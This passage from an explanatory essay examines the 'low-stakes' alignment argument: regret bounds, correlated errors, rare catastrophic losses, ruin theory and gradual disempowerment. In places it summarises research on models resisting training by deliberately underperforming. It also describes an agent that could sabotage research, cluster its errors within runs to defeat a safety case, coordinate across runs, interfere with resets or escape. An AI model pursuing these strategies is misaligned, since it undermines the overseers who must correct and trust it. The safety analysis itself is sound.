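A cue that reaches every copy at once is more dangerous. If the start of a new year triggers bad behaviour, all the copies may change on the same morning. With a ρ of $10 and a k of 1,000, they could lose $10,000 before the first correction takes effect. That loss is compatible with the low-stakes assumption if the correction then works.

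### Models that avoid what training would reinforce

Reinforcement learning also cannot reinforce a good response that the system never tries. Christiano assumed random exploration, which would help, but a capable model might influence how much it explores.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could resist training. They trained models with 14 billion weights to do badly on selected tasks, then rewarded good performance to see whether it would return. A model they had only instructed to do badly recovered within 100 training steps, but one they had trained to do badly still performed poorly after more than 500. In another experiment, a model improved in most contexts but got worse in those where it had learned to hold back, even though the researchers rewarded correct answers there too.

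Training the models on examples of good work was much more effective, because they no longer had to find good responses for themselves. Ten steps of this training raised one model's accuracy from 80 to 98 per cent in the contexts where it had held back. Another model's coding ability returned after about 100 steps. But someone has to supply the examples, which may be difficult for tasks that only the most capable systems do well.

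Jang and colleagues had deliberately trained models to resist in this way, so they also tested the leading models of the time for signs of the same resistance. When the models knew only that they were in training, they rarely held back to influence the outcome. When they had to discover facts about their training from files, a grader classed about 18 per cent of responses as this kind of resistance, even in the condition with the least information. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it, and the researchers concluded that models didn't yet have a natural tendency to resist. Other AI models could reliably detect the resistance, though the models trained to resist often described it openly in their reasoning.

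Training can strengthen the behaviour it should remove. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. In a 2024 experiment, reinforcement learning sharply increased a model's reasoning about complying only until training ended. That model had received a direct description of its situation, so critics could say it was playing a part. In the 2026 experiment, the model had to work out its situation from its surroundings. Developers therefore can't assume that more training always helps, though this doesn't show that ordinary deployed systems behave in the same way.

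### Networks that gradually stop learning

A system that doesn't resist training can still lose the ability to learn. The low-stakes argument depends on the system continuing to adapt for as long as people use it. But Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that standard neural networks get worse at learning new things after long training.

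In one experiment, networks learned to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, one pair after another. They reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear model, and sometimes worse, although the tasks hadn't got harder. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time. By the end, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

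The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot with a reinforcement learning method that developers use to align language models. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time it tried to walk, although its surroundings had not changed.

For a system trained online, this would mean that mistakes take longer and longer to correct. The average loss per decision could then rise over time, whereas under the regret theorem for convex losses it falls.

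Dohare and colleagues also found ways to prevent the decline. The most effective was to randomly reset a small fraction of little-used units during training. Penalising large weights also helped and kept one network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. They didn't run these experiments on large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) approaches the problem theoretically and cites work on several possible causes, including dormant units and changes in the shape of the loss.

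Developers can also avoid the problem by training a new network from scratch, as they commonly do when they have a lot of new data. For a large language model, this may cost millions of dollars each time. If preparing the replacement took three months, the longest time awestover supposed, the retraining delay could be three months for any mistake the old network could no longer unlearn.

Frequent retraining makes safety testing harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that when a model's weights keep changing, a safety evaluation describes an earlier version. If a new version comes out every five hours and a thorough test takes a day, the results are several versions old by the time the test finishes.

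### Correcting the system and repairing the world

Even if the clinic's developers retrain the office assistant the same afternoon it leaks a patient's record, and it never repeats the mistake, the forty recipients still have the record and the patient may still lose her job. Similarly, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but that didn't reverse any impulsive decisions people had made on the flattering version's advice.

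People can also repair the damage without correcting the system. If an agent deletes the same spreadsheet every night, the spreadsheet's owner can restore it every morning in ten minutes. If each restoration costs $5, the total over 250 working days is $1,250, and the average cost never falls. Every deletion is reversible and costs less than a ρ of $10, but the low-stakes argument still fails because the agent hasn't learned anything.

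For the argument to hold, developers must correct the system, but people need to repair the damage it causes only when the loss would otherwise exceed the bound ρ. Retraining the assistant after a leak can protect only later patients, so the clinic has to decide before using it whether it could accept one leaked record.

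## Averaging over many decisions

A clinic that could accept one leaked record might not accept fifty. Continued training keeps the average loss down, but the clinic still has to get through any year that turns out much worse than average. Good average behaviour is enough only if the total loss stays close to what people expected and they can bear a loss that large.

### When losses cancel out

Suppose an office assistant makes 10,000 decisions. Each costs between $0 and $10, with a mean of $1, so the expected total is $10,000. In principle the total could reach $100,000. How likely it is to get anywhere near that depends on whether the losses are independent, meaning that the cost of one decision gives no information about the cost of any other. If they are, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a bad total:

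P(total ≥ expected total + x) ≤ exp(−2x²/(nb²))

Here n is the number of decisions and b is the largest loss one decision can cause. With n at 10,000 and b at $10, the right-hand side equals 1 per cent when x is about $1,500. The assistant therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of costing more than about $11,500, which is 15 cents per decision above the expected cost. The chance that the total reaches $20,000 is less than one in 10⁸⁶, because far more decisions than expected would have to go badly for unrelated reasons.

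The inequality holds for every pattern of losses between $0 and $10, so the true risk is usually smaller than the bound it gives. If one decision in ten costs $10 and the rest cost nothing, the total has about a 1 per cent chance of passing $10,700.

With a million decisions instead of 10,000, the 1 per cent margin grows only tenfold, to about $15,000. Christiano's regret bound also grows with the square root of the number of decisions, but only because the system learns. Hoeffding's inequality applies even to a system that never learns, as long as its losses are independent and none can exceed b.

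### Adding risks and dividing them

For the office assistant, making a hundred times as many decisions cut the margin per decision from 15 cents to 1.5 cents but raised the margin on the total from $1,500 to $15,000. A firm with $5,000 set aside for bad luck could cover $1,500 but not $15,000.

The economist Paul Samuelson (1963) described in *Risk and Uncertainty* how easily people overlook this. He offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets, trusting the law of averages to make him a winner. He was right that he would almost certainly come out ahead, since he needed to call only 34 of the 100 tosses correctly. But a hundred bets raised the most he could lose from $100 to $10,000.

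Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility should refuse the whole series if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. He would turn down the last toss whatever had happened before it, so the second-to-last toss is effectively the last. He would turn that down too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

The condition about wealth matters because, as Samuelson himself warned, a long series might be worth taking if single bets became acceptable as the person got richer. Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with maximising expected utility, and quite usual. Karl Whelan, another economist, showed that people who become less averse to risk as their wealth grows accept a series of favourable bets only if their wealth is above a threshold, which rises with the number of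 bets. So a business that can afford to let an AI system take one gamble may not be able to afford a thousand, even if each is favourable on average.

Samuelson thought people misunderstood how insurers benefit from large numbers. A company that insures twice as many ships also doubles the range of its possible losses, but each owner's risk falls if more owners share the same ships. Likewise, his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2.

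Developers can use the same method. Suppose a payments agent has to send out $10,000, and any payment may go astray. If it makes 100 payments of $100, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 1 per cent chance that the loss will exceed the expected loss by more than about $1,500. If it makes 10,000 payments of $1, it could still lose the full $10,000, but that margin falls to about $150. This works only if the payments go astray independently. If the agent has the wrong account number for a supplier, it will send all of that supplier's payments to the wrong place, however small they are.

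### A safety case built on an error rate

The 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute is the most detailed attempt to base a safety argument on average behaviour. It covers the research agent in the offline data centre and a copy that answers developers' questions but can't run code. The research agent works on problems that would take a human researcher 5 to 15 days, and sends back something like a research paper at the end of each 12-hour run, before the reset.

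Developers use debate to check every action, and they retrain the agent on the results every k steps. They check the finished paper more strictly by training a separate version of the model to assess it, running the debate several times, and using the paper only if it passes every time.

The argument then has four steps. Training has taught the debaters to play so well that neither could do much better by changing its play. When they play that well, at most a fraction ε′ of their answers are wrong. Online training keeps the error rate during use below ε, which is slightly higher than ε′. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

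The last step compares the number of errors in one run with Z, the number of bad actions needed for serious harm. Buhl and colleagues consider whether the agent might sabotage research, smuggle out malicious code or escape from the data centre. They work through only sabotage, which might involve faked data, misleading experiments or bugs in the code. They expect sabotage to take many bad actions, partly because the sabotaged paper would have to pass the final check repeatedly.

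In the regret bound, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), the second term covers mistakes that the reward does not penalize. If human judges err at random, their errors should cancel out during training. But if the same kind of false claim consistently fools them, training rewards the system for making such claims, so it never learns to stop.

The second term grows in proportion to T, so it eventually overtakes the first. If the hidden constants are 1, this happens when T reaches (k/ε′)². With an ε′ of 1 per cent, that takes 10,000 decisions if retraining is immediate and 100 million if it is delayed by 100 decisions. From then on, faster retraining makes little difference, and developers have to improve the reward. They may be able to do this where a fixed test shows whether the work succeeded, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but much research has no such test.

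The regret bound can't replace the count of bad actions. If the thirtieth bad action completes a sabotage that costs $1 billion, its lasting loss is the full $1 billion, as with the last safeguard at the chemical plant. This makes ρ so large that the bound is useless. Counting bad actions avoids this problem, but the limit on the count has to hold within each run.

### The same error rate, four different risks

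For illustration, suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate ε is 1 per cent and Z is 30. The agent makes ten errors in an average run, a third of the 30 it would need.

If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about 1 in 5 million. At two runs a day, that would happen about once in 6,600 years.

Now suppose the agent makes no errors in 99 of every 100 runs, but in the remaining run every action is an error. The long-run error rate is still 1 per cent, yet the agent reaches Z once every 100 runs, or about once every 50 days.

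| How the errors fall | Errors in an average run | Chance of 30 or more in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 1% of actions | 10 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 1% of runs fail throughout; the rest have no errors | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% of runs have a 10% error rate; the rest have no errors | 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| A third of runs have exactly 30 errors; the rest have none | 10 | 1 in 3 |

The last row is the worst case, because if more than a third of runs had at least 30 errors, the average would be higher than ten. An agent planning sabotage would do best with this pattern, since it makes exactly 30 errors in some runs and none in the rest. In general, the chance of reaching Z errors can't exceed nε/Z, where n is the number of actions in a run. To keep the risk below 1 per cent without assuming anything about how errors fall, developers would need an error rate of 0.03 per cent instead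 of 1 per cent.

A long-run error rate limits the total number of errors across all runs, but not how many of them fall in the same run. Retraining during the run may help. If the debates catch the early errors and the developers retrain every 100 actions, a run that starts badly can improve. But retraining doesn't fix errors the judges can't recognise.

Testing is also less informative when errors cluster within runs. Suppose developers check 300 runs of 1,000 actions each and find no errors. If errors are independent, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000 actions. If each run either fails throughout or doesn't fail at all, they have made only 300 independent checks, and can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of runs fail.

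Buhl and colleagues suggest calculating the risk from a range of possible values for ε, each with its own probability. If those probabilities describe how the error rate varies from run to run, the calculation gives the right answer in every row of the table, but the probabilities are hard to find out.

The answer also depends heavily on Z. Buhl and colleagues note that online training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to succeed. If Z falls from 30 to 20, the chance that the agent reaches it rises from about 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 300, even if errors are independent and the error rate stays the same.

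### Why errors come together

People's errors are partly independent because people differ in training, habits and mood. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a question that misleads one will probably mislead the others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists further sources of correlated errors in AI research. Models may have learned from the same data or inherited bias from the same reward. Human reviewers share blind spots, and a whole field may rely on the same method.

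The paper describes ten hypothetical studies, each giving evidence that a new AI agent isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose each study would wrongly clear a dangerous agent 10 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would clear it only once in 10 billion cases. But if all ten relied on the same theory of how AI models behave, and went wrong only when that theory was wrong, they would all clear it 10 per cent of the time.

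Such correlations can be hard to find, because a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Because training favours research that people approve of, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

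The same concern applies to the final check on the agent's paper. If one debate misses a flaw 10 per cent of the time, five independent debates would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But all five would use the same checker, and if it misses a flaw in one debate, it may well miss it in the others.

Resetting the data centre between runs stops the agent from leaving itself notes, half-finished code or a record of which lies have worked. But the next run uses much the same model, and Buhl and colleagues mention that the runs might therefore coordinate without communicating. For example, copies of a model might all hide the same false result in different papers because each could predict what the others would do. Ten bad actions in each of three runs would then add up to 30, even though no run came close to Z.

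The agent might also interfere with the reset, or include misleading but not technically false statements that do damage only over many papers. Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns across outputs over long periods. They also think it plausible that human judges are better at spotting serious errors than trivial ones, which would make the undetected errors less harmful. This would help a great deal if true, but they don't rely on it. Overall, they say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

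### An objection from 2018

The problem of correlated errors came up well before this sketch, and before Christiano proposed the low-stakes assumption. In 2018, he and several critics discussed his ideas in the comments on Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. Christiano hoped to combine good average performance with a separate guarantee that the system would never fail catastrophically. One commenter doubted that these two guarantees would be enough for a system that helps with a task as important as preventing nuclear war.

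People can divide a large task into small decisions and use voting to protect it from occasional errors. If five copies vote on each decision and each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independent errors would produce a wrong majority about once in 100,000 decisions. But the commenter thought errors would be more likely to occur together, because they would come from a fault in the system's understanding. If all five copies share the same misunderstanding, the vote is wrong as often as a single copy, 1 per cent of the time.

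The commenter also made a more general objection. Christiano's two guarantees amount to judging a system by a score like this:

score = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o))

The first part is the average of f, which rates each action a that the system takes in response to an input o. In the second part, π(o) is how the system behaves on input o, c measures how catastrophic that behaviour is, and "max" selects the worst input. The score rates each response separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that the value of one response often depends on others.

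Suppose a system writes programs of 1,000 characters and gets 99.9 per cent of the characters right, and a single wrong character makes a program crash. If the errors are independent, only about 37 per cent of its programs run. If the errors all fall in one program out of every thousand, 99.9 per cent run, even though the average score per character is the same.

Correlated errors are better in this example, whereas they were worse in the data centre. One error is enough to crash a program, so there are fewer crashes when many errors fall in the same program. Sabotaging the data centre takes 30 errors, more than an average run contains, so spreading errors across runs is safer.

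The programming example also shows that the importance of a decision depends on earlier ones. The first wrong character ruins the program, and the second does no further harm. At the chemical plant, only the last mistake caused harm. In another of the commenter's examples, two copies of an AI system have to meet. Any meeting place would do, so each copy's choice looks perfect by itself, but they fail if they choose different places. Judging whole tasks doesn't solve the problem, because tasks also depend on one another.

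Christiano replied that the easiest way to judge a decision is by its marginal impact, the difference it makes given everything else. Like his later definition of lasting loss, this takes account of earlier decisions. He agreed that judging decisions this way can leave a system stuck. If a system has to get three things right to win a prize and currently gets none right, improving one of them earns nothing. He would leave this problem to the overseer, who could penalise the first mistake because they expect the trained system to get the other things right.

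He added that every decision-maker faces such difficulties, so they count against his approach only if some unaligned AI system could handle them better. He thought that being predictable enough for copies to coordinate was a separate problem, like being good at chess. He meant the guarantee against catastrophe to keep any single decision from becoming too important, though he accepted that it couldn't do so in every case. He had never meant it to make up for judging decisions one at a time.

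This reply is a good answer to whether an aligned system could compete with an unaligned one, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an average is safe to rely on. An overseer who penalises the first mistake has to know that it is the first of three, much as the plant's developers would need a list of all hundred safeguards. The reply also proposes nothing that would make errors less likely to occur together.

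Christiano had also argued that a checking process that does well on average would show that the system was safe at most steps of its training. Another commenter raised a related doubt, that if "most" meant 99 per cent, the system could still be dangerous at some of the others. Christiano suggested freezing a version that seemed safe and testing it for much longer. This would address danger that appears only at certain steps of training. But a frozen system no longer learns from the decisions it faces, so developers would lose the protection against distribution shift that online training provides.

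### "A thousand tiny pieces"

Even regular losses can add up to a disaster. Christiano describes a heavily safeguarded world that could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans couldn't understand.

Suppose the residents of a town value its public services at $10 million, and an AI system makes 1,000 decisions about those services, each of which can do up to $10,000 of lasting damage, or a thousandth of the total value. If people recognise the damage and retrain the system after each decision, Christiano's formula limits the total loss to about $316,000. If they can't recognise any of it, ε′ is 1 and the second term in the bound by Buhl and colleagues, ρε′T, comes to the full $10 million. The residents could then lose everything, even though ρ is small and no decision is worse than the others.

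In this example the system makes bad decisions and people fail to notice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in which each AI system may do exactly what its users ask. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI systems take over these roles one by one, people lose influence even if nobody plans it.

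Many of the individual steps look small and easy to reverse, though Kulveit and colleagues don't claim this. For example, a company that replaces a bookkeeper with an AI system could hire her back the following month. Rehiring her becomes harder once the company's competitors have also switched to AI and cut their prices. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, so after ten years few people may have trained as bookkeepers. By then, neither the bookkeepers nor any single company can restore the earlier situation.

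Attempts to repair one kind of damage can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes. But the government also becomes less dependent on its citizens for revenue, and they become more dependent on it for income. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to respond to their citizens. They argue that the combined effect could be "effectively irreversible" and could weaken the institutions people would normally use to change course.

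Regret may not include this harm at all, because it measures how much worse a system does than an aligned one. If "aligned" means doing what the user wants, an aligned system would also have replaced the bookkeeper, so the regret is zero for that decision and for every similar one. There is regret only if the aligned system considers what happens when thousands of companies make the same choice. Even then, keeping one bookkeeper in her job would hardly change the outcome.

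Accumulated harm can also lead to a sudden catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many lesser disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. That event may be no larger than earlier ones that people survived. Much of managing this risk would have to happen outside AI training, for example by controlling how AI enters the economy and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

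These are hypothetical scenarios that depend on the trend continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed many human workers, people would keep much of the influence that comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues also think that people can still intervene, although they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

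A limit on the loss from each decision can't show whether the total loss is becoming too large, so someone has to measure the total. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the share of national income that goes to workers. In the United States, workers' share of income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. If it fell by one percentage point a year, no single year's fall would look like a disaster, but the share would reach zero in sixty years.

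## Rare and very large losses

Tracking a total gives people time to react to a slow decline, but no warning of a single loss that does all the damage at once. The loss bound, ρ, is the most expected utility that any one decision can lose, as formally defined in Christiano's 2021 post *low stakes alignment*. An output can therefore stay within the bound because its average result is fine, and still turn out disastrously.

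Suppose a firm can choose between two agents to pay its bills. The wasteful agent loses $1 in unnecessary fees on every payment. The risky agent wastes nothing, but each of its payments has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the account to a thief, who takes $1 million. Both agents have an expected loss of $1 per decision, which is within a ρ of $10. Over 10,000 decisions, the wasteful agent loses exactly $10,000. The risky agent has a 99 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 1 per cent chance of losing at least $1 million.

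### Which chances ρ averages over

ρ doesn't average over everything. Consider an agent that normally pays bills correctly but once in a million decisions writes an instruction to send $1 million to a stranger. Its average loss is also $1 per decision. But that instruction is an output that costs $1 million every time, and ρ covers every output the system could produce, however unlikely. So ρ is $1 million, and the situation is high-stakes. A rare bad output counts in full, whereas bad luck after an ordinary output counts only at its average.

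What counts as luck depends on what people know. If the thief already has the password to the account, the outcome of the next payment is settled, even though the firm doesn't know it. The payment's expected cost is $1 given what the firm knows, but $1 million given what the thief knows. Christiano's definition uses the firm's kind of expectation.

A defender of the definition could reply that utility needn't be measured in dollars. If losing $1 million would close the firm and put forty people out of work, it is more than a million times as bad as losing $1. If the firm counts the theft as a $20 million loss, the expected loss is $20 per decision, which exceeds a ρ of $10. This reply is correct in principle, because someone who knew the right utilities and probabilities would need no separate limit on disasters. In practice, the firm would be relying on estimates of the probability and badness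 of an event that nobody there has ever seen.

### Learning from losses that almost never happen

Experience with the risky agent is a poor guide to either number. The true average loss is $1 per decision, but the average recorded over 10,000 decisions is $0 in 99 cases out of 100 and at least $100 in the rest. With no thefts recorded, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of a theft is below about 3 in 10,000, which is consistent with an expected loss of $300 per decision. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about testing AI models. If an event's probability is well below 1/n, then n samples will almost always contain no examples of it, so we can't use them to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

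Training faces the same difficulty. The loss that actually occurs is right on average, as Christiano's argument requires, but for the risky agent it is zero until the theft. In the standard analysis of gradient descent with a noisy signal, the regret bound depends on the signal's root-mean-square size, which here is

√(10⁻⁶ × ($1,000,000)²) = $1,000

If this $1,000 replaces ρ, retraining is immediate and the hidden constant is 1, then the bound over a million decisions is $1 million, which is also the expected loss of an agent that never learns. The guarantee becomes useful only after that many decisions, and by then the theft has probably happened.

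Still, $1,000 is far less than $1 million, which suggests that learning doesn't require a strict limit on the worst outcome. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) proved this for a simpler problem. A learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, each with its own fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, and sees only the reward from the action it took. Most earlier work assumed that extreme rewards are at least as rare as under a bell curve, which is true whenever rewards have fixed limits. The paper showed that finite variance is enough to keep regret from growing any faster than it does under that assumption. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it can be finite even when rewards have no limit.

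An ordinary average isn't reliable enough for this, because one extreme value can distort it for a long time. The researchers used estimates that are less sensitive to extreme values. One leaves out any value above a threshold that rises with the number of observations. Another divides the observations into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages.

Learning slows when the variance is infinite. For this case, the researchers assume only that the reward's size, raised to the power 1 + ε, has a finite average for some ε between 0 and 1. Worst-case regret over n decisions then grows roughly as n to the power 1/(1 + ε). Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret over a million decisions is 1,000 when ε is 1, 10,000 when it is 0.5 and about 285,000 when it is 0.1. A matching lower bound shows that no other method could do much better.

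The examples behind the lower bound show why. Suppose one action is worth 0.2 on average and another is worth 0.1. In a hard case with ε at 1, the better action yields 5 in 4 per cent of trials and the worse one yields 5 in 2 per cent. With ε at 0.5, the yield rises to 25 and the frequencies fall to 0.8 and 0.4 per cent. The averages stay the same, but a learner needs about five times as many trials to tell the actions apart.

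These results only partly support the low-stakes argument. They assume that each action's distribution stays fixed, so they don't cover distribution shift. The methods also require a limit on the variance, or on the weaker average, as an input, and developers may not know that limit.

Learning the average loss also doesn't make a single disaster acceptable. At 99 per cent confidence, the estimate that leaves out extreme values would ignore the risky agent's $1 million theft if it happened within the first 4.6 million decisions. This is statistically sound, because one theft is little evidence about the average, but the firm has still lost the money. If the wasteful agent's fees rose to $1.10 per payment, a learner that knew both averages perfectly would choose the risky agent every time. Its regret would be zero even when the theft happened, because regret compares only averages.

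### The average of the worst cases

Banks and insurers often limit expected shortfall, which at the 1 per cent level is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases. Over 10,000 decisions, the wasteful agent always loses $10,000, so its expected shortfall is also $10,000. All of the risky agent's losses fall in the worst 1 per cent of cases, so its expected shortfall is $10,000 ÷ 0.01, or $1 million. A firm that limited expected shortfall to $100,000 would accept the wasteful agent and reject the risky one. A limit on the mean can't separate them, because both lose $10,000 on average.

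A simpler rule would use the loss that the firm has only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. For the risky agent this is $0, because slightly more than 99 per cent of cases involve no theft, so the rule would ignore the possible theft. Expected shortfall avoids this problem by accounting for both how bad the worst cases are and how often they occur.

But the firm has to apply the limit to a whole period of use. For one payment by the risky agent, the expected shortfall is only $100, because the entire $1 expected loss falls in the worst 1 per cent of cases. Over 10,000 payments, the expected shortfall is $1 million.

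Expected shortfall is still an average, here taken over the worst 1 per cent of cases. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million both have an expected shortfall of $1 million, but a firm worth $5 million would survive only the smaller loss. A limit on expected shortfall is also no easier to check than a limit on the mean. If 99 periods out of 100 pass without a loss, the firm has to estimate the average of the worst 1 per cent from cases it has probably never observed.

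### The chance of ever having a catastrophe

For some losses, people care less about the average size than about whether the loss ever happens. A risk of one in a million per decision sounds negligible. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million decisions is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

AI systems can quickly reach a million decisions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a million decisions below 1 per cent, developers would need to reduce the risk per decision to about one in 100 million.

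Any constant risk of catastrophe per decision makes catastrophe nearly certain if the system runs for long enough. A falling risk can too, if it falls too slowly. Suppose continued training reduces the risk at decision t to 0.001/√t, from one in a thousand at the first decision to one in a million at the millionth. The average risk over those million decisions is only 2 in a million, but the risks add up to about 2, so the chance of a catastrophe by then is 86 per cent. After 100 million decisions it is practically 100 per cent. Christiano's regret bound has the same form, in which the average falls to zero while the total keeps growing. That is acceptable for small losses, but not for a loss that people can't allow even once.

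Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replaced the sum of losses with a product. They define μₜ as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at decision t, assuming none has happened yet. The agent's goal is to maximise

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T decisions safely. As in the later work on Heaven or Hell, the agent can ask a mentor for help, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's.

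The researchers first proved that these conditions aren't enough. If the agent asks for help on a share of decisions that shrinks towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses a world in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1. The researchers divide that range into equal sections. Within each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, but at the boundaries both are safe. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without breaking the rule about similar situations, and the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about which action is safe in the next.

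Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent makes a million decisions but asks for help only 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never receive an answer, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. If risk can change no faster than the distance between situations, a wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes at least 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000 at best. This result depends on choosing the number of sections carefully. With a million sections, each would be so small that the risk within it could rise very little, and even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

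The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every possible pattern of answers matches some policy in the class. If the mentor always refuses payments above some limit, the VC dimension is 1, because no limit would make him refuse a small payment and approve a larger one. In the impossible case, the answer in each section is independent of the others, so the dimension is 10,000. When the dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated, both the total regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help fall to zero as T grows.

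The agent works much as it does in the later paper. Its mistakes are rare, and each carries little risk. If one number describes each situation, the agent makes about 100 mistakes in a million decisions, each with a risk of about 1 in 10,000, so the total risk is about 1 per cent. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Over a longer run the agent makes more mistakes, but the risk of each one shrinks faster than their number grows.

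It also asks for help about 100,000 times. With ten numbers per situation, it would ask about 720,000 times and the regret would be around 0.5, so the guarantee would mean little. The agent is again only about as safe as its mentor, so Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If none exists, they think it may be better not to use AI there.

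They define catastrophe as irreparable harm of any kind, including smaller but still unacceptable harms such as a serious medical error. The word "unacceptable" is important because it excludes trivial irreparable harms, such as a broken cup.

### Reserves and ruin

Insurance mathematicians have a model in which a loss becomes permanent because of its size. An insurer starts with a reserve, receives a steady income from premiums and pays claims that arrive at random. If the reserve falls below zero, the insurer is ruined and can't earn the money back, because it no longer receives premiums. Mathematicians use the model to study how likely the insurer is to ever be ruined.

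The firm with the bill-paying agent is in a similar position. Suppose it earns $1.50 from each decision before losses, and the losses average $1. It then gains 50 cents per decision on average, so its reserve tends to grow. (If losses averaged more than income, ruin would be certain in the end.) When losses are independent and very large ones are rare enough, a standard result called Lundberg's inequality gives

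chance of ever being ruined ≤ e^(−Ru)

Here u is the starting reserve, X is the loss from one decision, and c is the income from it. R is the positive number for which the average of e^(R(X − c)) is 1. If each decision has a 10 per cent chance of losing $10, R is about 0.088 per dollar. A reserve of $53 then keeps the chance of ruin below 1 per cent, and each further $26 or so divides this upper limit on the chance of ruin by ten.

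The risky agent's losses also average $1 per decision, but their maximum is $1 million. The inequality still holds, but R is much smaller, so the reserve has to be about $6 million for the same 1 per cent limit. With a reserve of $100, the firm has about a two-in-three chance of eventually being ruined, because it probably won't save enough before the thefts occur.

For some losses, no R exists, so the exponential limit does not apply. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls such distributions fat-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme result falls more slowly than exponentially as the result gets larger. Suppose 10 per cent of decisions cause a loss and the chance that this loss exceeds x dollars is 1/(1 + x/10)². These losses still average $10, but one in 121 exceeds $100 and one in 10,000 exceeds $990. For a large reserve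 u, the chance of ruin is about 2/(1 + u/10), so cutting it to a tenth takes a reserve ten times as large.

| Losses averaging $1 per decision | Reserve for 1% chance of ruin | For 0.1% | For 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 in one decision out of ten | $53 | $79 | $105 |
| $1 million in one decision out of a million | $6.1 million | $9.1 million | $12.1 million |
| Heavy-tailed, averaging $10, in one decision out of ten | about $2,000 | about $20,000 | about $200,000 |

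Heavy tails also tend to change how ruin happens, because one enormous loss typically causes most of the damage. The firm with $10 losses fails only after an unlucky run of them, which gives its managers some time to notice and change the agent.

In the model, whether a loss is permanent depends on how much money the company has as well as the size of the loss. A company with $20 million can pay for the $1 million theft and earn the money back over the next two million decisions. The same theft closes a company with $100, which also loses every later profit. Christiano's condition that ρk should be small compared with the total value at stake is like a rule that no likely run of claims should use up the reserve. People's "reserve" is whatever they need to keep going and keep correcting the system, which may include money, working institutions and control of the training process.

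If many copies of an agent make the same error, their losses arrive together, and the calculation above is too optimistic. No reserve is large enough for a catastrophe such as an AI takeover, so saving more doesn't help. The chance of ever being ruined then stays low only if the risk falls fast enough, as in the work by Plaut and colleagues.

### When the argument for the bound is wrong
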